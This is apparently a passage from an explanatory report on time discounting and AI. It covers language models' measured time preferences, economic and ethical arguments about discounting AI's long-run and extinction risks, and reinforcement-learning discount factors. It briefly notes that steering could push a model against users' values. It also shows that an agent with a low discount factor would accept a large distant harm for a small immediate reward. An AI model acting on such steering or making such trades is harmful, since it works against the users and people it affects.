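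Steering could help developers correct a model that gives short-sighted advice. Mráz and Shenk point out that someone with bad intentions could also use steering to push a model towards decisions that conflict with its users' values.

### Hypothetical choices and behaviour

The models in these experiments received no money, and their choices had no consequences. A preference that appears in such choices may not affect the model's other behavior.

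Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models write better when an outcome they prefer is at stake. They worked out how each of seven models ranked outcomes such as lives saved in particular countries, then asked it to write essays, translations and other texts for a competition. They told it that a sponsor would fund one of the outcomes if its text won. Other models judged the texts without knowing which outcome was at stake. Texts written for a highly ranked outcome beat those written for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Directly urging the models to do well produced the better text 76.8% of the time, so they were able to improve.

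This is evidence against assuming that a model which chooses later payments will also work harder for distant benefits. The preferences measured in these tests may still affect advice and grading, because asking a model which of two options is better is the same kind of question used in the tests.

Some recent tests use multi-step tasks instead of single questions. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), a model can take a reward of 1 at any of twenty steps, which ends the task, or wait until the end for a reward of 2. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) uses a similar minute-by-minute task with several models at once.

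These tasks can reveal behaviour that discounting cannot explain. A model that discounts exponentially should wait at the first of the twenty steps only if its discount factor per step is above about 0.966. The remaining wait gets shorter with every step, so a model that had reason to wait at the start has more reason to wait later. A model that waits for ten steps and then takes the smaller reward is therefore not following any discount function, exponential or hyperbolic. It may have made a mistake, or copied other models whose choices it could see.

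A model can also seem impatient because it fails to plan. In a game with several moves, a model that considers only its next move makes the same choices as one that plans ahead but gives all later rewards a weight of zero. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore estimates both a discount factor and how often the model looks only one move ahead. A model's planning might improve without any change to its discount factor.

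None of these tests involves a delayed death, illness or other harm. Zhou and Ackerman, like Mazeika and colleagues, asked about lives saved but did not vary when the lives would be saved. The tests of time preference used only gains, so they cannot show whether models discount benefits and harms at different rates, as people often do. None of them offered the same gamble at different delays, so they also cannot show whether utility independence holds for language models.

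### Time preference in a model that grades

Suppose a model has to grade two pieces of advice on maintaining a town's water pipes. Advice A brings a benefit worth 10 immediately, and advice B brings one worth 30 in twenty years. At a discount rate of 3.8% a year, the lowest in *EconEvals*, B is worth about 14 today and gets the higher grade. At 11.4%, the highest rate, B is worth only about 3, so A gets the higher grade. If developers train a new model on these grades, the choice of grader will determine which kind of advice the new model learns to give.

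A steady bias of this kind does more harm than random errors, which tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons. Adding graders would help only if their biases differed.

This problem is still hypothetical, because none of these studies measured whether a model's time preference affects its grading. Researchers could test this by giving a grader pairs of equally well-written answers, stating the consequences of each, and changing only the dates of those consequences. They would also need to swap the order of the answers, because order strongly affected some of the smaller models. If the grader's choices changed with the dates, researchers could compare the discount rate those choices imply with the grader's discount rate for money.

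Developers could also tell the grader which discount rate to use, though someone would have to choose that rate and defend it. The results for sums of money suggest that large models would follow such an instruction, but grading advice is harder because the grader must also predict the advice's consequences.

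## Ethical arguments and economic models of discounting AI's effects

From 2003 to 2026, the British government discounted the effects of most public projects at 3.5% a year. Freeman and Groom (2026) break down this rate in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*. Half a percentage point was for pure time preference, two points were included because people would probably get richer, and one point covered catastrophes, individual deaths and the chance that a project would become obsolete.

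Only half a percentage point of the discount rate comes from counting later welfare as less important. The rest depends largely on forecasts that may be reasonable for a road but wrong for an AI system. Anyone choosing a rate for AI's effects therefore has to defend each part separately.

### Richer people in the future

The two points for wealth come from a formula that economists named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

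r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate for consumption, δ is the rate of pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. An extra pound does half as much good for someone twice as rich if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

To derive the formula, suppose an extra pound adds c^(−η) to the utility of someone whose consumption is c. After T years of growth, consumption is e^(gT) times as high, so an extra pound adds e^(−ηgT) times as much utility as it does today. Pure time preference multiplies this by e^(−δT), which gives a discount factor of e^(−(δ + ηg)T) and therefore a yearly discount rate of δ + ηg.

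With δ at 0 and η at 1, growth of 2% gives a discount rate of 2%. If AI raised growth to 10%, the rate would also be 10%, and a pound in fifty years would count for less than a penny today, compared with 37 pence at 2% growth. The pound would count for so little because its recipient would be 117 times as rich as people are now. Future welfare would still count as much as present welfare, because δ is 0.

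But that recipient is an average person. If AI makes a country ten times richer while displaced workers gain nothing, g is zero for those workers, and so is their discount rate if δ is zero. Freeman and Groom would give more weight to effects on poorer people instead of changing the discount rate. They recommend an η of 1.25, which gives someone with half the average income 2.4 times the weight of someone with the average income, and someone with a tenth of it about 18 times.

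### Deaths and extinction

The Ramsey formula is used to value small changes in consumption for people who will be alive anyway. A death takes away all the utility of the years someone would have lived, and those years do not become less valuable as people get richer.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) values a year of life in the US at about $250,000, or six times average consumption. In one version of his model, the utility of a year is 6 + ln(c), where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. If AI makes people ten times richer, a year has a utility of 8.3, and they would value it at 83 times today's consumption. Discounting for growth with η at 1 divides this by ten, giving 8.3, so a year of life lost in that richer world counts for more than one lost today, which counts for 6. Discounting for growth without raising the value of life would give 0.6 instead.

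British guidance avoided this mistake by discounting health at only 1.5%, on the grounds that the two percentage points added for rising wealth did not apply. Freeman and Groom prefer to convert health into money, let its value rise as people get richer, and discount it at the same rate as everything else. If the value rises by 2% a year and the discount rate is 3.5%, the result is almost the same as discounting health at 1.5%.

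Extinction is harder to fit into the formula because it determines whether there will be any consumption. Freeman and Groom say that the largest "transformational" projects, which may change the economy's growth rate, need an explicit welfare analysis instead of a standard discount rate. For irreversible environmental losses, they also recommend real options methods, which count the value of keeping a choice open.

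Suppose an AI system has a 90% chance of bringing a benefit of 10 and a 10% chance of doing permanent harm of 100. Deploying it now has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. If a year of testing would reveal whether the system is safe, the developer could wait and deploy it only if it is. Waiting would then have an expected value of 0.9 × 10 / 1.03 = 8.7 at a discount rate of 3%, or 8.4 at 7%. The discount rate therefore hardly affects the decision, which depends on what the testing would reveal.

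### The case against pure time preference

In 1928 Ramsey called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. He included a discount rate in some of his calculations, but his objection is still the standard one: later suffering matters as much as the same suffering now.

Derek Parfit gave the example of a person who leaves broken glass in a wood, where it injures a child a hundred years later. The injury hurts the child as much as it would have the next day. Parfit also noted that at a discount rate of 5%, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years.

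In *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen examined the usual reasons for discounting and argued that none is about time itself. Effects further in the future are often less certain, and future people may be richer, but these factors correlate only roughly with time, and an analyst can include them directly. Distance in space also goes with uncertainty and weaker ties, yet nobody proposes discounting people's welfare by a percentage for every mile.

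They treated the return on investment in the same way. If £1 million invested today would grow enough to compensate the victims of a later harm, the harm may matter less, but only if someone actually invests the money and pays the victims, and compensation can't help those who have died.

The philosopher John Broome distinguishes between discounting goods and discounting well-being. A tonne of rice may be worth less in a richer world because people there need it less, but it doesn't follow that their well-being is worth less. On his view, most of the discounting economists do can be legitimate even if δ is zero. A zero δ still has large consequences for how AI's harms are valued, because the welfare lost through a distant death or extinction is then discounted only for uncertainty about whether it will happen.

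### The case for pure time preference

One defence of discounting is based on special ties. Most people think it is acceptable for parents to care more about their own children than about strangers, and we are more closely tied to the next generation than to people born in a thousand years. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, describe an evolutionary version of this argument, in which children count for less because they carry only half of a parent's genes. If each generation counted half as much as the one before, and generations were thirty years apart, the discount rate would be 2.3% a year.

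A constant discount rate reflects special ties poorly, though. A person living in 3000 is hardly more of a stranger to us than one living in 2900, but at a discount rate of 2.3% the later person counts for only about a tenth as much. Parfit also argued that special ties may justify giving more help to those close to us, but do not excuse serious harm to others. A government may spend more on its own citizens' health than on foreigners', but it may not test nuclear weapons where the fallout will land only on foreigners. By this reasoning, having weaker ties to future people does not excuse a developer who releases an AI system that is dangerous to them.

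The economist Kenneth Arrow made a different argument, that complete impartiality would demand too much of people alive now. In a simple economy where output is proportional to capital and capital earns a return of R, the best share of income to save is

s = (1 − δ/R) / η

With η at 1.5 and no pure time preference (δ = 0), people should save two-thirds of their income for those who come later. If δ is 2% and R is 5%, they should save 40%. The share also depends heavily on η, and with η at 4 it is only 25% even if δ is zero.

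Cowen and Parfit replied that a limit on sacrifice should be stated directly rather than through a discount rate. A discount rate also reduces the weight given to distant harms that we could prevent with almost no sacrifice. For ordinary economic benefits, fast growth from AI would weaken Arrow's worry, since nobody has to go without so that much richer people can have slightly more. It would not weaken the worry about preventing extinction, because a very large future could still justify almost any sacrifice.

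Others argue that governments should respect people's actual preferences. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, the health economist Matthew Taylor says that people generally prefer good experiences sooner, and that public policy uses a discount rate to account for this. His colleague Hayden Holmes points out that people can't save health like money, and that many would accept slightly worse health now to be healthier later in life.

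It is also unclear which preferences a government should respect. Growiec and Prettner cite a meta-analysis of experiments that found an average discount rate of about 33% a year, while macroeconomic models typically use about 5%. When researchers asked people about saving lives, the answers depended on how the question was worded. People's impatience about their own money is also weak evidence of how they think a government should treat future generations, who cannot vote or take part in the experiments.

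If humanity lasts forever and δ is zero, a future with a utility of 1 every year and a future with a utility of 2 every year both have an infinite total, so their totals cannot show that the second is better. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no other numerical score can fully fix this, because none can both rise whenever one generation gains and nobody loses and stay the same whenever two generations swap utility levels.

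Critics of pure time preference can compare running totals of utility instead of giving each future a single score. A future with a utility of 2 every year is then better than one with 1 every year, because its total is ahead at every date. This method can't rank pairs of futures whose totals keep overtaking each other. Critics can also assume a constant yearly chance that humanity ends. If that chance is 0.1%, a utility of 1 every year has an expected total of about 1,000 without any pure time preference. The expected total is finite only if the chance of extinction doesn't fall towards zero too quickly.

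None of these arguments seems to justify a substantial constant rate of pure time preference for serious harms. The argument from excessive demands is the strongest, but it supports a cap on how much people today owe future generations.

### What experts recommend

Economists who specialise in discounting disagree about the rate of pure time preference (δ), but much less about the final discount rate. Drupp, Freeman, Groom and Nesje surveyed about 200 of them for *Discounting Disentangled* (2018). The most common answer for δ was zero, the median was 0.5%, the mean was 1.1% and the highest was 8%. Welfare a century from now keeps 61% of its weight at a rate of 0.5%, 33% at 1.1%, and less than 0.05% at 8%.

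Experts recommended discount rates for long-term public projects that ranged from 0% to 10%, with a median of 2%. More than three-quarters of them found 2% acceptable, and more than nine in ten were comfortable with some rate between 1% and 3%. Many did not get their recommended rate simply by putting their own values of δ, η and g into the Ramsey formula.

This agreement concerns consumption in an economy growing at roughly the usual pace. The experts' average growth forecast was 1.7% a year. They did not have to say what discount rate they would use if AI made growth six times as fast, or how they would value a risk of extinction.

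### Uncertainty about the rate

Doubt about the correct discount rate lowers the rate that applies to the distant future. Martin Weitzman demonstrated this in 1998. Suppose there is an equal chance that the right rate is 1% or 7%. The average rate is 4%, but the average that matters is the average of the discount factors:

| Delay | Factor at 1% | Factor at 7% | Average factor | Equivalent yearly rate |
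|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.990 | 0.935 | 0.962 | 3.9% |
| 10 years | 0.905 | 0.508 | 0.707 | 3.5% |
| 50 years | 0.608 | 0.034 | 0.321 | 2.3% |
| 100 years | 0.370 | 0.001 | 0.185 | 1.7% |
| 500 years | 0.007 | nearly 0 | 0.003 | 1.1% |

After a hundred years, the 7% case contributes almost nothing to the average, so the equivalent rate is close to 1% and gets closer as the delay grows.

Christian Gollier pointed out that the same reasoning seems to give the opposite answer if we ask what a pound invested today will be worth later. After a hundred years it will be worth £2.70 at 1% or £868 at 7%. The average is £435, which implies a rate of 6.3%. Gollier and Weitzman resolved the conflict in 2010 by accounting for how much people would value an extra pound in each case. When people adjust their saving to the rate they face, both calculations give a rate that falls towards the lowest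 possible one.

The result also requires the uncertainty to persist. If a new coin toss set the rate at 1% or 7% each year, high and low years would largely cancel out, and the equivalent rate would stay at 3.9% forever. Freeman and Groom found that ordinary fluctuations in British consumption between 1830 and 2025 were too small and too brief to make the rate fall by much. Only uncertainty about which long-run growth pattern the country is in produced a clear decline, of about 0.75 percentage points over a century.

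AI creates that kind of doubt. Suppose there is an equal chance that AI permanently raises growth to 10% or leaves it at 1.5%. With δ at 0 and η at 1, the equivalent discount rate over fifty years is 2.9%, about half the average of the two. The mere possibility of explosive growth is therefore not a reason to ignore AI's later effects on people's consumption, because those effects still matter a good deal if the growth never comes.

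Weitzman's argument is about uncertain facts, such as future growth. Averaging the discount factors of people who disagree about ethics uses the same arithmetic but needs a separate justification. It can also lead an agent that uses the average to change its plans as time passes.

### Official rates in Britain and the United States

In September 2026 the British Treasury said it would cut its main discount rate from 3.5% to 3% to give more weight to benefits that take years to arrive, according to Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026). The Budget confirmed the cut, and the University of York (2026) reports that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. The table compares the earlier schedule, as HM Treasury describes it, with the rates Freeman and Groom recommended.

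| Years from now | Earlier rate | Recommended rate | Recommended for social insurance projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 31–75 | 3.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| 76–125 | 2.5% | 2.25% | 0.75% |

Each rate applies only to the years in its own row. A benefit of £1,000 in a hundred years was worth £51 under the earlier schedule and would be worth £78 under the recommended one. Since 2018 the Treasury has also limited its calculations to 125 years. For later effects, Freeman and Groom recommend an explicit analysis of welfare, because tiny changes in the discount rate would otherwise determine the result.

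The recommended 3% is calculated differently from the old 3.5% and no longer includes an allowance for extinction and individual deaths. Freeman and Groom keep δ at 0.5%, raise η to 1.25 and lower expected growth to 1.5%. They then subtract half a percentage point because the possibility of economic disaster makes it worth saving more. This gives 1.875%, which they round to 2% after comparing it with bond yields, foreign guidelines and a survey. Another 1% covers the risk that a project's benefits arrive mainly when the country is doing well and needs them least.

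If growth were 10%, the same formula would give 12.5% instead of 1.875%. The review's plausible range for growth has an upper limit of 1.75%, but it recommends updating the discount rate every five years, or sooner if growth forecasts change substantially.

"Social insurance" means a project that pays off mainly in a disaster, such as preparing for a pandemic. Work to limit the damage from an AI catastrophe might qualify, though the review does not discuss it. A benefit thirty years away counts for 64% of its value at a discount rate of 1.5% and 41% at 3%. The lower rate accounts for help being worth more when people are poor, so using two rates here is not inconsistent in the way that discounting benefits at 5% and harms at 2% was for the earlier evaluator. An analyst who valued help separately in good and bad times could use a single rate of pure time preference for both.

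In the United States, guidance from 2003 required federal agencies to discount the effects of regulations at annual rates of both 3% and 7%. The lower rate approximates the rate at which people trade present for future consumption, and the higher one approximates the pre-tax return on private capital. A benefit of $1 million in a hundred years is worth about $52,000 today at 3% and $1,150 at 7%. The Biden administration replaced both rates with 2% in 2023, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered the White House budget office to restore the 2003 guidance. Under that guidance, agencies may also add a calculation at a lower rate for effects on later generations.

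### Growth against the risk of extinction

Jones's model shows how little the discount rate can matter to a decision about AI. Society chooses how long to use a powerful AI. Each year of use makes everyone richer by g but carries a risk h of human extinction. To keep the model simple, Jones has all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which the survivors keep the same consumption forever. With N people, T years of use and starting consumption c₀, expected welfare is

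e^(−hT) · u(c₀ · e^(gT)) · N/δ

The first term is the chance of survival, and the second is the utility of a year at the new level of consumption. Dividing by δ adds up all later years with discounting. (Jones himself writes ρ for the discount rate and uses δ for the extinction risk.)

One more year of use raises consumption by g and puts every future year of life at risk with probability h. If v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, society should continue as long as

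h · v(c) ≤ g

Neither N nor δ appears in this condition, because both only rescale the welfare of every option.

Suppose that using the AI raises consumption by 10% a year (g) and carries a 1% annual chance of extinction (h). It is then worth continuing to use it until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, up from six times at the start. In the version with utility 6 + ln(c), consumption has to rise 55-fold to reach that point, which takes 40 years. The chance of extinction over that period is one in three. Expected utility is then 0.67 × 10 = 6.7 a year, compared with 6 for never using the AI.

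Jones does not present this as a forecast and says his extinction risks are made up. If h is 2% instead of 1%, society should not use the AI at all. The shape of the utility function matters just as much. The 40-year answer assumes that η is 1, but if η is 2, the best choice is four and a half years of use, with a 57% rise in consumption and a 4% risk of extinction. Utility then cannot exceed 7, so even infinite consumption would justify a risk of at most one in seven.

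The discount rate cancels out only because the growth and the extinction risk arrive together. Suppose AI would permanently raise annual utility from 6 to 10. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting for this gain, using Jones's utility numbers but different timing.

| Rate of pure time preference | Gains and extinction both immediate | Extinction 50 years after the gains | Gains 50 years after the risk |
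|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 40% | 51% | 34% |
| 1% | 40% | 66% | 29% |
| 2% | 40% | 100% | 20% |
| 5% | 40% | 100% | 5% |

At a 2% discount rate, society would accept certain extinction in fifty years in return for fifty very rich years before it. If the danger comes first and the benefits take decades, the same rate makes society more cautious. Whether discounting favours faster AI development therefore depends on whether the benefits or the harms come first.

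### Extinction risk as a source of impatience

Growiec and Prettner reverse the question and ask what the risk of extinction does to the discount rate. They leave out every other reason for discounting. Each year, humanity dies out with probability M, and if it survives, each person dies with probability m. For someone who cares only about their own life, expected utility is

Σ (1 − m)^t · (1 − M)^t · u(c_t)

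This person discounts at roughly m + M and has no reason to distinguish between the two ways of dying.

Someone who cares about their descendants as much as about themselves discounts the future only for the risk of extinction, M. Births replace the people who die, so if the family neither grows nor shrinks, the discount factor is (1 − M)^t. With an individual risk of 2% and an extinction risk of 0.1%, the selfish person discounts at about 2.1% and the altruistic one at 0.1%. If both learn that the extinction risk is really 1%, their rates rise to about 3% and 1%, which is a far larger relative increase for the altruistic person. Growiec and Prettner get the same basic result for people who care about average instead of total welfare, and for a "selfish gene" that counts children as partial copies.

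They conclude that acknowledging the risk of extinction makes people more impatient, which reduces their incentive to prevent it. This would help explain why societies spend so little on catastrophic risks, including those from AI.

The conclusion holds for some kinds of prevention but not for others. A higher extinction risk weakens the incentive to make a small, fixed reduction in risk, but strengthens the incentive to remove the risk permanently. Suppose that welfare is constant and people also discount at 1% a year for other reasons. With an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, the whole future is worth about 91 years of present welfare. With a risk of 1%, it is worth only 50. Lowering this year's risk by 0.1 percentage points is therefore worth 0.09 years of welfare in the safer world and 0.05 in the more dangerous one. Removing the risk permanently is worth about 9 years in the safer world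 and 50 in the more dangerous one.

M is a forecast, so it belongs in the calculation even for people who reject pure time preference. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change set δ at 0.1% a year solely to account for the risk of extinction, which implies almost a one-in-ten chance of extinction per century. An analyst who already models extinction from AI as a possible outcome, as Jones does, must exclude that risk from the discount rate to avoid counting it twice.

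### Superintelligence and the people alive today

Jones concludes from his model that caution is warranted when η is 2 or more, but he finds an exception. If AI also leads to medical advances that lower death rates, large extinction risks can become acceptable, because longer lives do not lose their value as quickly as extra consumption does. He finds that this can hold even at low discount rates.

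In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive now will die of something. His models take a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who already exist. They allow for discounting, progress in safety and changes in the quality of life. He concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and that under many assumptions the best plan is to reach superintelligence quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

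A simple calculation, separate from Bostrom's model, shows how sensitive this kind of argument can be to discounting. Suppose a person has a 2.5% chance of dying each year and so expects to live another 40 years. A successful superintelligence would extend this to 80 or 1,000 years of equally good life, and a failure would kill them at once. The table gives the highest chance of failure they should accept.

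| Yearly discount rate | Life expectancy rises to 80 years | Life expectancy rises to 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 96% |
| 1% | 36% | 69% |
| 3% | 23% | 44% |
| 5% | 17% | 32% |

Discounting makes a person more cautious about taking an immediate risk to gain extra years of life, because most of those years are far away. Justifying a large risk for the sake of very long lives therefore requires a low discount rate for those lives.

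The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for speeding up AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. He objects on his own behalf as well as that of future generations, because he is 58 and worries that an AI catastrophe could kill him before he reaches 65.

The person-affecting view matters even more than the discount rate. In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains that he originally planned to analyse the timing from an impersonal perspective as well, but set this aside. He also stresses that judging the best timing would require considering other factors.

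From an impersonal perspective, the discount rate is again decisive. Suppose that delaying superintelligence by a year lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point, and that humanity would otherwise last a million years at today's level of welfare. Without discounting, the delay saves 10,000 years of welfare on average, far more than a year's delay could plausibly lose. With a pure time preference of 1% a year, the entire future is worth only about 100 years of present welfare, so the delay saves about one year of welfare.

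## Formal results on horizons and discount factors in an AI's objective

The standard objective for training AI agents contains a discount factor, so developers have to choose its value even if they have not considered the ethics of discounting. Researchers have worked out which preferences such an objective can represent and when it leads an agent to abandon its plans.

### The discounted return

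In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in a series of steps and receives a reward, which is a number, after each one. Training aims to increase the expected value of the discounted return:

G = r(0) + γ · r(1) + γ² · r(2) + ...

Here r(k) is the reward k steps from now and γ (gamma) is the discount factor per step. This is Samuelson's formula with rewards in place of yearly utilities.

The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1 / (1 − γ), which serves as a rough horizon. It is 100 steps if γ is 0.99 and 1,000 steps if γ is 0.999. At γ = 0.99, rewards after the first 100 steps still carry 37% of the total weight, so the horizon is not a cut-off. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, mention that such a factor can be justified by assuming that the agent has a probability of 1 − γ of dying at each step and does not care what happens afterwards. The rough horizon is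 then the agent's expected lifetime.

How steeply a given γ discounts the future depends on how long each step lasts. If each step is a day, a γ of 0.99 reduces the weight of a reward one year away to 2.5%. Matching a discount rate of 3% a year would take a γ of about 0.99992, which gives a horizon of roughly 34 years. Small changes in γ also have large effects when it is close to 1. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant reward by more than 10%.

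### A value judgement or a training aid

Some developers choose the discount factor γ to express how much rewards matter when they come later. Others lower it because training is steadier when an agent's score depends less on distant, noisy rewards. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, notes that researchers have treated discounting both as part of the task and as a tool for optimisation or preventing overfitting.

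The agent's incentives are the same in both cases. At γ = 0.99, a harm of 100 that arrives after 1,000 steps lowers the return by about 0.004, so an agent that maximises the return would cause it for an immediate reward of 0.01. Developers who chose 0.99 only to keep training stable may not endorse that trade. They can at least check for it by scoring the trained agent over a much longer period, with a discount factor they are willing to defend.

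### End dates and averages

Developers can also avoid γ. They can set a fixed end date, counting every reward up to that date in full and ignoring later ones, or they can maximise the average reward per step over an unlimited future.

Suppose an AI system manages a farm in weekly steps, and a normal harvest is worth 1 a week. Intensive farming yields 3 a week for 50 weeks but exhausts the soil, which then yields 0.5 a week forever. Restoring the soil yields nothing for 200 weeks and 1.2 a week after that. The table shows the scores of the three plans under each objective.

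| Plan | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | Total over 100 weeks | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal farming | 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Intensive farming | 149 | 622 | 175 | 0.5 |
| Restoring the soil | 16 | 982 | 0 | 1.2 |

Each plan is optimal under at least one objective. A weekly γ of 0.99 discounts the future steeply, at a rate of 69% a year, whereas 0.999 corresponds to about 5%.

The average gives full weight to permanent effects and none to temporary ones, however long they last. Restoring the soil would still score 1.2 even if the farm produced nothing for the first two thousand years. A fixed end date becomes a problem as it approaches, because in week 99 the system has no reason to protect the soil for week 101.

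### Which agents keep to their plans

An agent's discounting is time-consistent if the agent never changes its plan merely because time has passed. Lattimore and Hutter proved exactly when this holds. Let d(k, t) be the weight that an agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. The agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is some number α(k) such that

d(k, t) = α(k) · d(1, t) for every t from k onwards

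As time passes, the remaining weights may all change by the same factor, but their ratios must stay the same. The proof assumes separate time steps, finitely many actions and observations, rewards between 0 and 1, and an expected discounted value that shrinks towards zero in the far future.

If the weights depend only on delay, consistency requires that moving forward one step multiply every remaining weight by the same number. Each weight is then a fixed fraction of the one before, so exponential discounting is the only consistent choice. A fixed end date is also consistent, because the weights depend on calendar dates rather than delays. A rolling window, in which the agent always looks the same number of steps ahead, is inconsistent.

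Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which an agent with a rolling window never collects a reward. The agent can take a reward of 1/2 now, 2/3 at the next step, 3/4 at the one after, and so on. If it looks only at the current step and the next one, it prefers to wait for 2/3. One step later it prefers to wait for 3/4, and it keeps waiting forever. An exponential discounter with a γ of 0.9 waits twice and collects 3/4.

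This is an extreme case. Game-playing programs often look a fixed number of moves ahead, and Lattimore and Hutter say that serious inconsistency seems rare in these programs, presumably because few games reward endless delay. They also prove that nearly consistent weights cause only small losses, so rounding errors in γ do little harm.

### A discount factor that depends on the action

Pitis's 2019 paper asks what form of discounting follows from rational choice. Four of his seven axioms are the usual ones behind expected utility. The other three are:

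- Two plans that lead to exactly the same behaviour are equally good.
- The agent ranks plans for the future in the same order before and after its next action.
- Following a plan for more and more steps before switching to another brings the utility ever closer to that of following the plan forever.

He also assumes that the agent's preferences do not depend on what happened before its current state, unless the state itself records it. From this he derives

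U(s, a, Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, Π)]

The agent is in state s, takes action a, arrives in state s′ and then follows the plan Π. The key step resembles the derivation of the formula for utility independence. The agent ranks the remaining plans, and gambles between them, in the same order before and after the action, so its utilities before and after can differ only by a shift, R, and a positive multiplier, Γ.

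The axioms allow Γ to vary between actions, which makes sense if actions take different amounts of time. If an hour's delay multiplies later value by 0.99, an action that takes a week should multiply it by 0.18. Γ can even exceed 1 for some actions, as long as the agent discounts in the long run. Earlier theorists ruled this out by requiring every conceivable sequence of events to have bounded utility. Pitis replies that an agent need not value impossible sequences, such as a chess game in which White plays the same pawn move forever.

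A fixed γ cannot represent all the preferences these axioms allow. In Pitis's example, an agent walks forever along one of three paths on a cliff, and can jump down to a lower path but not climb back up. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the middle one 0 and the high one 50. If a model has one state for each path and a fixed γ, and it assigns the correct values to the best routes, it ranks two of the paths in the wrong order.

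However, Pitis also proves that for any fixed γ below 1, some reward function makes the right behaviour optimal and gives it the right value. That reward is

R(s, a) = U\*(s, a) − γ · E[U\*(s′)]

where U\* is the true utility of acting optimally from then on. A low γ therefore does not prove that an agent neglects the future, because the reward can make up for it. In the extreme case of γ = 0, the reward for each action is simply its whole long-run value. But to write such a reward, developers would already need to know the true utilities, and the resulting model may still misjudge plans that are not optimal. Real agents are rarely optimal.

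### When a reward can express a goal

Many researchers accept the "reward hypothesis", which holds that any goal amounts to maximising a sum of rewards. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) work out the conditions a goal must meet for this to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over gambles between histories. They count one plan as better than another if, from some point onwards, its history so far is always at least as good as the other's.

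If these preferences satisfy the four axioms of expected utility, a reward always exists, but it may depend on everything that has happened. For the reward to depend only on the latest event, the preferences must also satisfy a fifth axiom. This axiom requires that, for any two histories A and B and any event t that could come before them, the preference for "t, then A" over "t, then B" is γ(t) times as strong as the preference for A over B. The factor γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t.

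The five axioms hold if and only if there is a reward r and a discount function γ such that

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

for every event t and history h. The preferences themselves determine whether the objective has a constant discount factor, no discounting, or discount factors that vary from one event to the next.

The correlation-averse city from the earlier traffic example violates the fifth axiom, because its attitude to risk in the second year can depend on how well the first year went. In a simpler case from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1, and its designer strongly dislikes variation in the total. The best policy is to choose 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, which requires the agent to remember the first reward. Adding the first reward to the description of the current state solves the problem here, but in general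 a reward that depends on history requires a record of everything that has happened.

### Combining objectives with different discount factors

AI systems often serve several people or purposes, whose discount factors may differ. Pitis (2023) proves that no single discount factor can then represent the combined objective. The proof assumes that each objective, and the combination, satisfies the axioms of expected utility and ranks future plans consistently over time. It also assumes that every objective has some influence, that the method of combining them works for any set of objectives, and that the combination is indifferent between two plans whenever all the objectives are. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, these assumptions imply that the combined value is a weighted sum of the separate values.

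This leads to a contradiction unless the two objectives have the same discount rate. If two plans are equally good by the first objective but not by the second, the choice between them depends only on the second, so the combination must discount that choice at the second objective's rate. By the same argument with the objectives swapped, the combination must also use the first objective's rate.

The solution is to let the weights change. After each step, the agent multiplies the weight of each objective by that objective's own discount factor. Suppose a city's AI system gives equal weight to residents' convenience, with a γ of 0.9, and to the condition of its bridges, with a γ of 0.99. If we rescale the weights to add up to 1 after each step, the combined discount factor is their weighted average:

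| Steps taken | Weight on convenience | Weight on bridges | Factor for the next step | Rough horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.945 | 18 steps |
| 10 | 28% | 72% | 0.965 | 29 steps |
| 20 | 13% | 87% | 0.978 | 46 steps |
| 50 | 0.8% | 99.2% | 0.989 | 93 steps |

The combined factor rises towards that of the more patient objective, much as Weitzman's averaged discount rate falls towards the lowest possible rate. Suppose an outcome 50 steps away has equal value under both objectives. Its correct weight is 0.31. A developer who kept the factor at 0.945 would give it a weight of 0.06, about a fifth of the correct weight, and one who kept the factor at 0.99 would give it 0.61, about twice the correct weight.

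The agent therefore has to keep track of how far along it is, but one extra number for each objective is enough, without a full history. The theorem determines only the ratio of the weights, and rescaling them to add up to 1 is one of several options. Pitis stresses that choosing among these options is a question about values, which he leaves open.

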